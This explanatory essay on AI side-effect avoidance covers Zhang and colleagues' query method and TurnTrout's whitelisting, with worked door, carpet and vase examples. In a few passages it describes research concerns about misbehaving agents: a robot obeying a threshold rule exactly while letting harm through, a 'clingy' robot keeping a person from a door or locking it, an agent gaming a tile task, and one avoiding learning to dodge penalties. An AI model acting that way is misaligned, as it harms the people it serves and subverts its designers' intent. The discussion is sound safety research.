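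If the robot can ask about only two features, the best question is about the carpet and d2. In the worst case, the carpet is locked and the robot goes round the boxes in 9 steps, unaware that it could have moved b1 and arrived in 6. Adding b1 to the question would reduce the maximum regret to 2, and asking about all four relevant features would reduce it to zero. Asking about boxes 1 and 2, as in the slides, would not help here, because neither box matters until the robot has permission to open d2. Even if it were allowed to move both boxes, it would still take the detour.

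If the user says that d2 is free and the carpet is not, the agent could stop asking questions, since it now has a safe 9-step route. It could also go on to ask about the boxes, since a question about b1 might save 3 steps and one about b2 might save 2. Zhang and colleagues mention such sequences of questions but work out the theory for a single interruption.

Minimax regret ignores how likely each answer is. Suppose the carpet is white, and the user has only a 20 per cent chance of allowing muddy wheels on it but a 90 per cent chance of allowing the robot to open door d2. Asking about the carpet then saves an average of 0.2 × 11 = 2.2 steps, and asking about d2 saves 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The minimax-regret agent still asks about the carpet. The criterion is easier to defend when the agent has no idea which changes the user is likely to allow, which is how the paper presents the problem.

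### Searching without trying every question

MMRQ-k, the algorithm that finds the best question, saves computation in part because the adversary's best choice is always to free exactly the features that one alternative route needs and lock everything else. The agent can therefore find a question's maximum regret by checking only the dominating policies that change at most k unknown features, which DomPolicies has already listed, instead of every combination of an alternative question and a set of true permissions.

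MMRQ-k also avoids evaluating every question. It starts with one question, finds the route that the adversary would use against it, and adds that route's features to a working set. Then it evaluates other questions made from the working set. Zhang and colleagues prove that once the adversary's routes add no new features, the best question made from the working set is the best overall.

In the house with k = 2, the algorithm might begin with the carpet and d2. The adversary responds with the route past b1, which adds b1 to the working set. The set now contains three features, which allows two more questions. The adversary uses the same route against the carpet and b1, with a regret of 9. It uses the carpet against b1 and d2, with a regret of 11. Neither response adds a new feature, so the search ends after three of the six possible pairs, and the agent never considers asking about b2.

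A further test lets MMRQ-k skip a question without calculating its regret. Suppose the agent has found that the adversary would use the route past b1 against a question about the carpet and b1. A question about the carpet and b2 covers none of the features on that route, so the adversary can use the same route to cause at least as much regret. The second question can't be better than the first, so MMRQ-k skips it.

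Zhang and colleagues compared their algorithm with Chain of Adversaries, a faster heuristic they adapted from earlier work by Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier. The heuristic starts with an empty question, finds the route that would cause the most regret among those whose features still fit in the question, adds those features and repeats. In the house example with costs, it correctly picks the carpet and then d2. But it never removes a feature it has added, so it can miss the best question. In an example on the researchers' slides, with three carpets and two features per question, its question has a worst-case regret of 10, compared with 1 for the best question.

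### Ten carpets placed at random

The experiment uses a simpler world than the house. A robot starts in the bottom left corner of a six-by-six grid and has to turn off a switch in the top right. It can move north, east or north-east. In each trial, the program places ten clean carpets at random in the 25 cells outside the left column and top row, so a path along those two edges is always safe.

Entering a carpeted cell costs nothing, while the reward for any other cell is a random number between −1 and 0. The robot therefore usually prefers to walk on the carpets, and it does not know which of them the user minds about. Each carpet is one unknown feature. The robot may ask one question about k carpets before it moves, and the discount factor is 1, so later costs count in full. The researchers ran 1,500 trials and compared six methods:

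- *brute force*, which finds the relevant features and then evaluates every question about k of them
- *MMRQ-k*
- *Chain of Adversaries*
- *k random carpets* from among the relevant ones
- *k random carpets* from all ten
- *no question*

They scored each question by its maximum regret, rescaled so that the best possible question gets 0 and a useless one gets 1. For example, in the house with costs and k = 2, asking about the carpet and b1 would score (9 − 3) / (11 − 3) = 0.75.

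MMRQ-k matched brute force in every case, as the proofs guarantee. It was also much faster as k grew, and the researchers report brute-force times only up to k = 3. Chain of Adversaries was faster still, as Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) acknowledge in *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, a three-page version of the work. They add that the random methods were the fastest but gave considerably worse questions.

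The greedy heuristic often found the best question when k was small, but did worse as k increased. When k was close to the number of unknown carpets, few different questions were possible, and every method that asked anything did well. If there were fewer than k relevant carpets, a question could include all of them, and only the methods that ignored relevance or asked nothing did worse. MMRQ-k had the greatest advantage between these extremes, where many questions were possible. Among the plotted results, its advantage was largest with k = 4 and all ten carpets relevant, which allows 210 different questions.

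They also scored the methods by expected regret, assuming that the user would call an unknown feature free with probability p. When p was very low, hardly any question helped, so the choice of method made little difference. When p was close to 1, the greedy heuristic did about as well as MMRQ-k. For values in between, MMRQ-k did better. This is some evidence that the algorithm is useful beyond the worst case. But if p is the same for every feature, the test doesn't cover cases like the white carpet, in which the agent has good reason to expect different answers about different features.

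The results support a claim about choosing questions efficiently, but they provide little evidence about safety, which the linear program guarantees in advance for any world that fits the model. No human answered the questions, and every feature had the same two values, clean and dirty, which the program stored exactly. A safe path always existed because the researchers had kept two edges of the grid clear. MMRQ-k needs such a path because it measures improvement over a policy that the agent already has.

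### Permissions with conditions

A yes or no for each feature expresses people's wishes only crudely. Zhang and colleagues consider users who would let the robot move a box a short distance but not across the room. A user might also let it leave interior doors open as long as an exterior door, such as d3, stays closed. In these cases, permission applies to particular values of a feature or to combinations of values.

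Their most developed example is a door that the robot may open if it closes it again before the task ends. They call such a feature *revertible*. The idea is close to Weld and Etzioni's restore command, but the linear program can't express it directly, because it forbids states regardless of how the agent reached them. They solve this by treating time as a feature, so that d2 may be open at step 5 but not at the final step.

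This also creates new questions, since whether d2 is locked and whether the robot must close it are separate questions. If the robot can ask two questions, the greedy heuristic selects both of these, because favorable answers would let the robot walk through d2 and leave it open. MMRQ-k selects the question of whether d2 is locked and the question of whether the carpet is locked. Closing a door takes only one extra step, so permission to leave it open would save very little, while permission to cross the carpet could save many steps.

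The drawback is that DomPolicies has to consider sets of value combinations instead of sets of features, and in the worst case there are as many combinations as there are states. Zhang and colleagues propose several ways to simplify the problem without making the agent less safe. The agent can treat every door as one it must close again, even if the user would let it leave some open. If all the boxes are certain to have the same permission, it can ask about just one of them. It can also ignore policies that would change more unknown features than it can ask about.

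Such shortcuts may produce a poor question but not a harmful act, because the agent plans its final route separately, after the reply, and still treats every feature without permission as locked. If it already has a safe policy, the worst result of a bad question is that it learns nothing useful. This argument does not cover approximations in planning the final route, which may lose the safety guarantee when a world is too large for the exact linear program.

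### What the designer has to supply

The guarantee assumes that the agent has a complete model of the house, including what every action does to every feature. According to the sequel, both papers also assume that permissions are independent, so the agent learns nothing about one box from hearing about another, and that features change only when the agent changes them.

As in Weld and Etzioni's planner, the baseline is the starting state, so changes that the robot did not cause count against it. If the model included a small chance that the wind blows door d2 open while the robot is walking, the program would have no solution unless the robot could keep the door closed.

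The survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) classifies the side effects that the method handles as deterministic, irreversible, avoidable and observable, and as not preventing the agent from finishing its task. "Irreversible" fits the mathematics even for a door, which can be opened and closed again, because the basic version counts a change against the agent even if the agent undoes it a moment later.

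In May 2018, before the conference, a seminar at Cambridge discussed the paper together with Armstrong and Levinstein's. In the seminar notice, *Approaches to avoiding negative side effects*, Garriga Alonso (2018) called the method reasonably efficient to compute but pointed out that it applies only to factored MDPs with discrete states. Garriga Alonso also doubted that the human feedback would scale. The paper's experiment doesn't show whether it would, because it used only ten features, all of them carpets, and simulated the user with a line of code.

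Like the earlier planner, the agent avoids side effects only on features that someone has listed. Zhang and colleagues mention scaring the cat as a change that a housekeeping robot might cause, but if the model has no feature for the cat's mood, nothing stops the robot from frightening it repeatedly. Although the agent treats unknown features as locked, it in effect treats features missing from the model as free.

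Asking the user does not solve this, because the agent can ask only about features in its model, and she has to understand them the same way it does. The sequel assumes that she does, but Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that the user's and the agent's descriptions may not match, and say that finding descriptions people can interpret is largely an open problem. If she says that d2 must not change, she probably means that the robot should not leave the door open for the cat. The agent takes her to mean that a variable must keep its starting value. It then needs a rule for deciding which value a door has when it is closed but unlocked, or slightly ajar, and the paper does not provide one.

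## Object classes and the half-open door, the objection of 2018

The missing rule came up in 2018, in the comments under *Worrying about the Vase*, a forum post of 16 June by Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout. The post proposed whitelisting, a different way to define change, and a commenter asked what advantages it had over the method of Zhang and colleagues. Part of Turner's answer was a question about doors. Whitelisting needs no feature for the state of a door, because it depends only on what kinds of object are present and whether one kind has turned into another.

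### Permitted changes of class

A whitelist is a list of permitted changes, with every other change penalised or forbidden. Zhang and colleagues in effect keep a whitelist of features, whereas TurnTrout's list contains transitions from one class of object to another, such as from egg to omelette. The agent divides what it observes into objects and gives each object a probability of belonging to each class. For instance, it may think that something on a desk is a chair with probability 0.5, a phone with probability 0.3 and a computer with probability 0.2. If an action moves probability from one class to another and the list does not permit that transition, the agent incurs a penalty proportional to the amount moved.

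A supervisor can show the agent videos of acceptable changes instead of writing the list by hand, and the agent adds those transitions to its list. If the videos leave out an acceptable change, the agent misses an opportunity but does no harm, at least when its classes fit the world.

Each transition has a direction, so the list can permit mending a vase without permitting breaking one. A simple distance between states would penalise both equally. TurnTrout also argued that if people accept a change from a to b and another from b to c, they should accept a change from a to c. One commenter pointed out that the agent might still have to pass through b, which could be much harder than going directly. The designer can fix this by adding the direct transition to the list, and a program can easily find all such transitions.

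Suppose a robot knocks over a vase, and its beliefs about the object change as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Class | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | 0.80 | 0.08 | −0.72 |
| Jug | 0.15 | 0.02 | −0.13 |
| Shards | 0.05 | 0.90 | +0.85 |

Only shards gained probability, so 0.72 moved from vase to shards and 0.13 from jug to shards. If the list permits neither transition, the total to penalize is 0.85. With a penalty weight of 10, breaking the vase reduces the robot's reward by 8.5. Going round it might take two extra steps at a loss of 1 each, so the robot goes round. If more than one class had gained probability, the designer would need another rule to decide where each gain came from, such as dividing it in proportion to the losses.

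Real classifiers also change their estimates when nothing has happened. If a shadow makes the classifier shift 0.04 of its probability from "vase" to "jug", the robot incurs a penalty of 0.4 for a vase it never touched. To prevent this, TurnTrout reduces the penalty according to the probability that the shift was noise, but he recognised that slow changes could then go largely unpenalised. If a robot stops watering a plant, the classifier may shift 0.85 from "plant" to "dead plant" over a hundred steps, an average of only 0.0085 per step, which looks like noise.

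### From names to distances

Class names are a crude way to describe change, and TurnTrout thought that a latent space might do better. A latent space is a set of coordinates that a neural network learns for describing what it has seen, ideally with similar objects close together. The agent represents each object as a point z. For every change in the supervisor's videos, it records the starting and finishing points. It then scores a new change from z₁ to z₂ by its distance from the most similar permitted change:

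dissimilarity(z₁, z₂) = min over permitted changes of [ d(z₁, z_start) + d(z₂, z_end) ]

Here d is straight-line distance. Suppose the space has two dimensions and the only permitted change is frying a hen's egg, from (2, 1) to (2, 4). The table shows the scores for three other changes.

| Change | From | To | Score by the formula | Straight distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frying a quail's egg | (2.3, 1.4) | (2.3, 4.4) | 1.0 | 3.0 |
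| Breaking a vase | (6, 1) | (6, 5) | 8.1 | 4.0 |
| A little dust settling on the vase | (6, 1) | (6, 1.1) | 8.9 | 0.1 |

The main attraction of this version is that the quail's egg gets a low score although no video showed one. But the formula penalises the dust more than the breakage, because in this space a dusty vase is further from a fried egg than shards are. TurnTrout offered the formula only as one possibility, and he also suggested picturing each permitted change as a one-way wormhole. The formula could be corrected by letting the agent travel either directly or through a wormhole, and basing the penalty on the shorter route. The scores would then be 1.0 for the dust, 4.0 for the breakage and 0.1 for the quail's egg, which is a sensible order.

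### A hundred small grids

TurnTrout tested the version with class names in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, none larger than five cells by five. He compared two agents that used Q-learning, which learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action in each state. Both received a reward for reaching the goal quickly and no explicit penalty for breaking objects, but one also had the whitelist penalty.

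The agents had no camera, so the program simulated a classifier by drawing its confidence in each object's true class from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation that ranged from 0 to 0.175. The whitelisting agent allowed for this noise statistically. With reasonable amounts of noise, it completed every level without a side effect, while the ordinary agent broke over 80 vases. As the noise increased, the whitelisting agent failed to finish up to about 10 of the 100 levels, but the ordinary agent finished them all.

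Noise mostly made the agent too cautious, which is better than making it too careless. At the highest noise setting, the classifier gave the true class a probability below 50% in only about 5% of readings. Its output could leave doubt about whether an object was a vase, but every object belonged to one of the designer's classes. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty can still work when the classifier's output is uncertain. It doesn't show how the agent would treat an object halfway between two classes, because it included no such object.

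In the comments, TurnTrout wrote that he had made the problem easier by assuming a "friendly ontology". An ontology is the set of objects, properties and relations in which an agent describes the world. His post lists what this one has to provide, and he did not claim that it always would:

- The agent can divide what it observes into separate objects, without having to recognise a forest, a tree and the tree's bark at the same time.
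- The classes describe the vast majority of harmful side effects, at least indirectly. An agent with no class for polluted air might still incur penalties for the damage that pollution does to other things.
- The agent keeps the same ontology.

Fields and the sky are hard to fit to the first assumption, since neither is obviously an object. TurnTrout thought the agent didn't need to represent everything.

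### The question about the door

The commenter who raised the paper by Zhang and colleagues called it closely related work that also used whitelists. TurnTrout welcomed the resemblance and acknowledged that the other method guarantees the agent obeys the list. He then listed several advantages of his own method.

Two advantages of TurnTrout's method come from using a penalty instead of a prohibition. His agent can accept a small unknown effect in return for a large reward, and it can act when no perfect outcome is available. The linear program of Zhang and colleagues does neither in its basic form. But they had mentioned that a programmer could replace their constraint with a heavy penalty, and a moderate one would allow the same flexibility, though it would lose the constraint's guarantee. These advantages therefore do not depend on object classes. The linear program already includes transition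 probabilities, although TurnTrout believed that only his method, as it stood, worked where actions have uncertain results.

He also said that his method did not require a complete model of the world, though he conceded that it needs a fairly accurate one to work out what would have happened without the agent. His main complaint was that the other method requires somebody to list every possible side effect. If that is practical, he argued, then so is marking each one as good or bad, which only doubles the work. This argument seems to overlook that a manufacturer could list the features once for a thousand similar homes, but the people in each home would have to mark them separately.

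TurnTrout remarked that the number of features grows very quickly with the complexity of the surroundings, and asked how the method could apply to the real world at all. In his example, the user permits the robot to open an interior door. He asked how the robot would work out whether the door is open outside a toy model. The door might be closed but unlocked, or slightly ajar, and he asked, "Where is the line drawn?"

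His question raises three difficulties, and solving one doesn't solve the others. Someone has to draw a line between "open" and "closed" so that every position of the door counts as one or the other. The robot has to work out the door's position from its sensors. And the line has to suit the reason people want the door open or closed.

### Eighty centimetres of door

Consider a door 80 cm wide. When it stands at an angle θ to its frame, the gap between its free edge and the frame is

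gap = 2 × 80 × sin(θ/2) cm

which is about 7 cm at 5 degrees and 14 cm at 10 degrees. Suppose the household has a cat that needs 8 cm to squeeze through, that fire regulations require the door to latch, and that the room beyond is unheated. As a rough measure of lost heat, multiply the width of the gap by the hours it lasts, on the assumption that more air escapes through a wider gap.

| What the robot leaves behind | Gap | Can the cat get out? | Will the door hold back a fire? | Heat lost (cm × hours) |
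|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed and latched | 0 | no | yes | 0 |
| Resting against the latch for 8 hours (0.2°) | 0.3 cm | if it pushes | no | 2 |
| Ajar for 8 hours (5°) | 7 cm | if it pushes | no | 56 |
| Ajar for 8 hours (10°) | 14 cm | yes | no | 112 |
| Wide open for 10 seconds, then latched | 80 cm, then 0 | yes, if it is quick | yes, once latched | 0.2 |

For the cat, the natural line between open and closed is at 5.7 degrees, where the gap reaches 8 cm, unless the door swings easily enough for the cat to push it. For a fire, the angle hardly matters because the latch has to engage, and a door that only rests against it can swing open. For heating, there is no such line, because the heat loss depends on both how wide the door is open and for how long. A door left open at 0.2 degrees, which most people would call closed, loses ten times as much heat in eight hours as a wide-open door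 loses in ten seconds.

A closed door can also be locked or unlocked. It looks the same either way, but the difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to keep a burglar out or leave in a hurry.

#### Where to draw the line

Suppose the designer counts the door as open from 10 degrees. If a robot finds it latched and leaves it at 9 degrees, the robot's model registers no change, although there is now a gap of 12.6 cm. The cat escapes and the fire door is useless, but the robot has followed the rule exactly. Zhang and colleagues' safety guarantee still holds mathematically, because it concerns the feature, and the feature's value is still "closed".

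Suppose instead that any movement of more than a tenth of a degree counts as a change, which is only 1.4 mm at the door's free edge. If the door is already ajar, the draught from a passing robot might move it that far. The linear program rules out even a small chance of this, so the robot is not allowed to walk past the door, even though it isn't going to use it. With a penalty, the robot could accept a small expected loss, but it would still take needless detours when the weight was high.

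An intermediate threshold would work for the cat, but the fire door needs a much stricter one. Applying that stricter threshold to every door would stop the robot from nudging a bedroom door, which nobody would mind.

#### How to read the value

Suppose the designer sets the threshold at 5 degrees, and the robot estimates the angle from a camera with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 3 degrees. It will then mistake a closed door for an open one about 5 per cent of the time. If the door is actually open 8 degrees, wide enough for the cat, the robot will classify it as closed about 16 per cent of the time.

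If the robot averages nine independent readings, the typical error falls to 1 degree, and it misses the door at 8 degrees only about once in 740 attempts. But averaging can't show whether 5 degrees was the right threshold, or whether the door is locked, since a closed door has an angle of zero either way. The robot could try the handle, but that might release the latch and create the change it was checking for.

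#### Which line matters

Even with a perfect angle sensor and a precise definition of "open", the robot could still be wrong about what people want done with the door. Opening it does harm in a house where the cat must not get out, while closing it does harm in a house where the cat's food is behind it. The physical change is the same size in both houses, so any rule based on degrees would treat them the same way.

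This difficulty also affects changes that a sensor detects easily. If the door is treated as revertible, the robot only has to close it afterwards. That is enough for the heating and the fire regulations, but a cat can get out while the robot is walking through. Protecting the cat would require Zhang and colleagues' original, stricter rule.

### Finer values, purposes, questions and caution

The simplest fix is to give the door more values, such as locked, latched, resting, ajar and open. This separates a locked door from an unlocked one, and a latched fire door from one that only looks closed. The added values fit the framework of Zhang and colleagues, who already considered permissions for particular values. But the designer still has to choose which angles count as "ajar", and if they include both 3 and 9 degrees, the new values will not protect the cat. Using whole degrees from 0 to 90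 would give 91 values and 8,190 possible transitions between them, compared with 20 for the five named values. Most users would have no opinion about the difference between 34 and 35 degrees.

Another repair is to define values by what people use the door for. The features might be "the cat can get out", "the fire door is latched" and "heat lost today". Each threshold is then set where it matters to people, and it can change with the household. For example, a kitten that needs only a 5 cm gap lowers the threshold to 3.6 degrees. However, somebody must now list purposes instead of positions, and can just as easily miss one, such as leaving an office door ajar to show that visitors are welcome. The values are also harder to determine, since the robot has to know about the cat as well as the door.

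A commenter under TurnTrout's post made a similar proposal for objects in general. Some objects would be off limits, the agent could do anything with others, and it could move the rest as long as they kept their function. It could handle a book, but not leave it illegible or out of reach. TurnTrout replied that this changes the problem from avoiding unknown effects on unknown objects to learning what to do with each object. He preferred a cruder boundary that also ruled out some good outcomes. The commenter had suggested machine-readable tags to record each object's function. That seems practical for fire doors, which come from a factory and have a fixed purpose, but it would not help much with the office door, whose meaning depends on the person inside.

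Asking the user is a more efficient way to deal with purposes, because she can draw on knowledge that the robot lacks, such as the contents of Zhang and colleagues' boxes. If the robot asks, "May I leave the kitchen door open by about 12 cm?", she will probably think of the cat even if the robot's model has no cat in it. But a robot that classifies a door open by 9 degrees as closed won't ask, because it detects no change. It will ask only if the designer has divided the door's positions into fine enough classes, and if the classes are very fine, it will ask a great many questions.

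TurnTrout also wanted his agent to ask questions. If a forbidden transition keeps blocking otherwise rewarding plans, the agent could propose adding it to the list of allowed transitions. He specified that the agent should be indifferent to the answer, so that it has no reason to manipulate the person answering. The agent would ask only about transitions that affect its plans, much as the agent of Zhang and colleagues asks only about relevant features, but it would have to detect a transition before it could ask about it.

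A cautious designer might tell the robot to treat every doubtful value as changed. Suppose the camera has the same error of 3 degrees, and the robot counts a door as changed whenever the measured angle is more than 1 degree. A single reading of a latched door then gives a false alarm about 37 per cent of the time. In a house with three latched doors, the robot will wrongly conclude about three times in four that at least one has changed. If the rule forbids changes, the robot may have no permitted plan, and if the rule penalises them, it has a reason to spend time rechecking doors it never touched.

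Caution works better where a reliable, specific sensor exists. A contact switch on a fire door can show whether the latch is engaged, and it is sensible to treat a broken switch as an open door. But in this case someone has already decided that the latch matters and fitted the switch to detect it.

### A door ajar is still a door

TurnTrout's whitelisting method seems to avoid the question of where to draw the line, since it has no feature called "door state". In the simplest version, the robot is almost certain that the object is a door, whether it stands at 0, 5 or 90 degrees. Opening it moves no probability between classes, so the method doesn't record the change and the robot incurs no penalty. The robot can then leave the door open for the cat, even if this lets heat out and breaches fire regulations.

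To record whether a door is open, the designer has to add "open door" and "closed door" as classes, which again raises the question of when a door counts as open. The problem is milder here because the classifier outputs a probability instead of a single answer. Suppose it gives "open door" a probability of 0 for a latched door, 0.2 at 5 degrees, 0.5 at 10 and 0.95 at 30. With a penalty weight of 10, a robot that starts with the door latched would incur penalties of 2, 5 and 9.5 at those three angles. The penalty doesn't jump at 10 degrees, so the robot gains little by stopping at 9.

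But these probabilities measure the classifier's uncertainty about a label, not harm. They depend on which photographs people labelled "open". If the labellers followed a strict rule, such as "open from 10 degrees", a better classifier would come closer to giving 0 at 9 degrees and 1 at 11, which would restore the jump. And a fire door resting against its latch would look closed in almost every photograph, so the robot would receive almost no penalty for the most dangerous position.

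The whitelist has its own difficulty with doors. A video of a person walking through a door and closing it behind them shows two transitions, from closed to open and from open to closed. If the agent adds both to its list, it may leave the door open, because the list doesn't require the second transition to follow the first. Zhang and colleagues could express that condition by including time in the state.

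The latent-space version could remove the need for named values, because a network might place a door open 5 degrees close to a closed door and one open 90 degrees far away. But the network would still have to learn those distances, and no single distance measure can suit the cat, the fire and the heating, because the same door positions rank differently for each.

Whitelisting works on the vase because ordinary language has a different word, "shards", for what is left after it breaks. But people use the same word for a door in every position.

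### Floors, hard drives and traffic lights

TurnTrout gave several cases of his own in which harm leaves the classes unchanged. In one, the list does not permit a tiled floor to change from "floor" to "tiles", so the agent at first avoids breaking it up. Later the agent comes to regard the floor as a collection of tiles, and this change in its ontology alters what the list means, though the list itself is the same. The agent can then pull up the tiles without penalty, because they are still tiles afterwards.

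He had at first been optimistic about this problem. He thought a change of ontology should leave the score of any world the same. That requirement is reasonable, but he expected it would be hard to prove that a whitelist met it, even if somebody could identify how the old objects corresponded to the new ones. Another commenter would not assume that researchers could identify which part of an AI system was its ontology.

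In a second case, an agent passes a strong magnet over a hard drive. This may destroy years of work, but the object is still a hard drive. TurnTrout did not see how to represent this loss sensibly, even in a latent space. A designer can at least add a few classes for a door, but the important differences in a drive lie in the arrangement of billions of bits, which a camera cannot see. *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* (Klassen, 2022) later addressed a related kind of harm. It introduced the term "epistemic side effects" for unintended changes to what agents know or believe, and gave a way for a learning agent to avoid harmful ones in some cases. If the drive held the only copy of a family's address book, wiping it would leave them unable to find out where their friends live. But an agent that protected the family's knowledge might not protect the bits on the drive, or vice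 versa.

Some harm also happens out of sight. The agent has to distinguish a vase leaving the camera's view from a vase ceasing to exist. It also has to account for how unseen objects continue to affect one another. Otherwise it could start a vase rolling towards the edge of a shelf, look away, and turn back to find shards. It would treat the shards as a new object and so record no transition from vase to shards.

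The commenter Abram Demski saw a related danger in penalising changes of belief, which gives the agent a reason to learn as little as possible. A robot that never looks back at a door never revises its belief that the door is closed. TurnTrout had also noticed the problem, but regarded it as part of the broader question of how to make agents want to learn about the world. Treating every unobserved door as changed could remove the incentive, but the robot would again spend its time checking doors.

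Demski considered it more damaging that a whitelisting agent, like an agent with a starting-state baseline, has a reason to stop other people from changing things. TurnTrout called this *clinginess* and described it as a gaping hole in impact measures generally. He suggested a quota, under which the agent is penalised only for transitions beyond the number that would have occurred without it. This helps with a person who would have opened the door anyway, but not with one who opens it because the robot is there, perhaps to let it through. A clingy robot might keep that person away from the door, or lock it. In 2019 TurnTrout rejected the approach altogether in a post titled "World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact".

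Even when the classes are right, the agent has to decide how far each permission extends. One commenter imagined an agent that may paint tiles any colour. Its list of permitted changes needs separate entries for red to blue, blue to red and so on. Ten colours give 90 such changes, and the supervisor's videos will not show them all, so the agent has to generalise from a few examples. But if an agent learns from painted tiles that any permitted colour change is also permitted in reverse, and it then controls traffic lights, it might conclude that it may turn a green light red because it may turn a red light green.

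TurnTrout accepted the objection. He expected that, in a latent space, permitting one kind of painting would reduce the penalty for other kinds without removing it, but he did not see how to get reasonable generalisation in both cases. Wider permission also weakens a benefit he had claimed for whitelisting, that it discourages cheating. In his example, an agent must find the shortest path of blue tiles and has a can of blue paint. The whitelist discourages it from painting its own path only if the change from red tile to blue tile is not listed, which is no longer true once the user permits painting.

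The same problem arises when a robot learns about doors by watching people in a house. If it sees them leave the kitchen, bedroom and bathroom doors ajar, it may conclude that it can leave any door ajar. To exclude the fire door, it needs a separate class for fire doors or a feature that marks them. Each such exception lengthens the description, which the designer hoped to keep short.

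## How the number of features grows, and what asking the user can save, 2018–2020

Each exception, such as the fire door, adds one entry to the designer's list. TurnTrout worried about much faster growth. He wrote that the number of features and values increases extremely quickly with the complexity of the surroundings, and he thought this would leave nobody able to write a compact list. Whether he was right depends on which task grows, because writing a list, judging its entries, planning with it and asking a user about it take very different amounts of work.

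### Counting what is in a house

Suppose a house contains n objects, and each has m properties, such as whether it is clean, intact or switched on. The list also records r relations for each ordered pair of objects, such as whether the first rests on the second. Order matters because a cup on a table is different from a table on a cup. There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so

number of features = nm + rn(n − 1)

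The table assumes five properties, two relations and only two values for every feature.

| Objects | Properties | Relations | Features in all | Digits in the number of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 180 | 230 | 70 |
| 100 | 500 | 19,800 | 20,300 | 6,111 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,998,000 | 2,003,000 | 602,964 |

Increasing the number of objects from 10 to 100 makes the list about 88 times as long, and nearly all the new entries are relations. The number of relations among three objects grows even faster. For 100 objects, recording which ones stand between which two others would take another 485,100 features.

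A designer could shorten the list by recording relations only between neighbouring objects. If each object has five neighbours, 100 objects need 500 + 2 × 100 × 5 = 1,500 features, and the list grows in proportion to the number of objects in the house. But a robot can bring distant objects together. If it moves a bottle of bleach from the cellar into the food cupboard, the list has no feature for the dangerous relation between the bleach and the food, because they were on different floors when the designer made the list.

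Each extra two-valued feature doubles the number of states. Some combinations are impossible, since a cup and a table can't each rest on the other, but far too many remain to examine one by one. Each extra feature also doubles the number of ways to lock some features and free the others. With 230 unknown features, an agent that could not rule any of them out would have 2²³⁰ sets of locked features to consider.

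### Four costs

Writing the list takes less work than its length suggests. A program can generate all 20,300 entries from an inventory of 100 objects and seven templates, five for properties and two for relations. In this sense, a compact list exists. But if nobody thinks of a template for smell, the list lacks that property for every object in the house, and the program can't add it.

If a person takes five seconds to mark each feature as free or locked, 230 features take 19 minutes and 20,300 take 28 hours. The later marks may also be worse. *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning* (2020), a paper on training robots with human evaluations, warns that the quality of feedback may fall as people tire and that harder tasks need more feedback.

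The cost of planning depends on the number of states. *Discovering Hidden Structure in Factored MDPs* describes the solution methods of its time as scaling poorly, and proposes short statements that each cover many states. One type, called a nogood, is a combination of facts that prevents the agent from reaching its goal. For example, if a flat battery makes the goal unreachable, the planner can dismiss every state with a flat battery at once.

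Planners also save work by dropping features. *Sample Efficient Feature Selection for Factored MDPs* (2017) assumes that each problem has a set of necessary features, and that ignoring the others doesn't change how much reward the best policy can earn. This is sensible for the task itself, but it removes the features that matter for side effects. If a vase neither slows the robot nor affects its reward, the planner can ignore the vase and still find the fastest route, which may go straight through it. Penalizing the robot for breaking the vase makes that feature necessary again, and penalizing it for changing anything makes every feature necessary.

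How much the robot must ask the user depends on how many features are relevant. A feature is relevant when at least one optimal policy would change it if permitted. The number of relevant features depends more on the task than on the size of the house. A robot fetching a cup from the kitchen has no reason to ask about boxes in the attic, however many there are.

Relations between objects weaken this advantage. Suppose a house has 100 objects and each pair has two relations in each direction. A robot that moves one box may then change 396 features, four for each of the other 99 objects. Because the agent treats unknown features as locked, it needs permission to change each one. A user won't answer 396 questions about a single push, so the designer has to let one question cover the whole move.

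### Whether to label the whole list

TurnTrout argued that labelling the features only doubles the work of listing them, and wrote this as O(2|Φ|) = O(|Φ|). Here |Φ| is the number of features, and O describes how work grows, ignoring constant factors. In the house with 100 objects, listing and labelling every feature takes 40,600 steps, compared with 20,300 for listing alone.

The arithmetic is correct, but it counts writing an entry and judging it as equal steps. A program can generate the entries, but only the user knows which changes she minds. Zhang and colleagues reject asking her about every feature because it would be "unbearably tedious". Similarly, Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use a lot of computation to choose questions because they consider it more important to reduce the effort of working out the rewards. Most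 of the 28 hours of labelling would also be wasted. If the robot's possible routes change only 12 features, judging those takes one minute.

Saving the user's time is a good reason not to label every feature, but somebody still has to list them all, which was TurnTrout's complaint. The list also matters more for safety than the labels do, because the agent protects listed features even if nobody has labeled them, but doesn't protect features missing from the list.

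### When every route changes something

The 2018 method looked for improvements on a safe route that the robot already had. In the 2020 sequel by Zhang and colleagues, the robot starts without a known safe route. Every route to the switch in their revised house either dirties the carpet or involves opening door d2 and moving a box. The robot asks the user about one feature at a time until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. If none exists, it stops and tells the user that it can't do the task safely.

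A robot that stands still changes nothing, so the researchers had to prevent standing still from counting as a safe policy. They added a constraint to the linear program that requires a minimum expected number of visits to states in which the task is done. They also gave the robot the probability that the user would call each unknown feature free. The 2018 method had no such probabilities and chose its question by the worst case. The new method tries to ask as few questions as possible on average.

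The paper illustrates the problem with two routes and unnamed features, which we can call a carpet, a box and a chair. Both routes cross the carpet, then one requires moving the box and the other requires moving the chair. The carpet is free with probability 0.5, and the box and the chair are each free with probability 0.6.

A natural rule is to take the route most likely to be safe and ask about the feature on it that is most likely to be free. Both routes have a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the robot can start with the box. If the user says yes, it asks about the carpet, and the answer settles the matter. If she says no, it asks about the chair, and then about the carpet if the chair is free. On average this takes

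0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3) = 2.24 questions

It is better to start with the carpet. Since both routes cross it, a refusal ends the search after one question. If the user says yes, the robot asks about the box, and about the chair only if the box is locked. The average is then

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 1.7 questions

### Two covering problems

The robot could find the best order for its questions by comparing every possible plan, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of relevant features. Zhang and colleagues instead relate each way the questioning can end to a set-cover problem, which means choosing a few items that include at least one from every group on a list.

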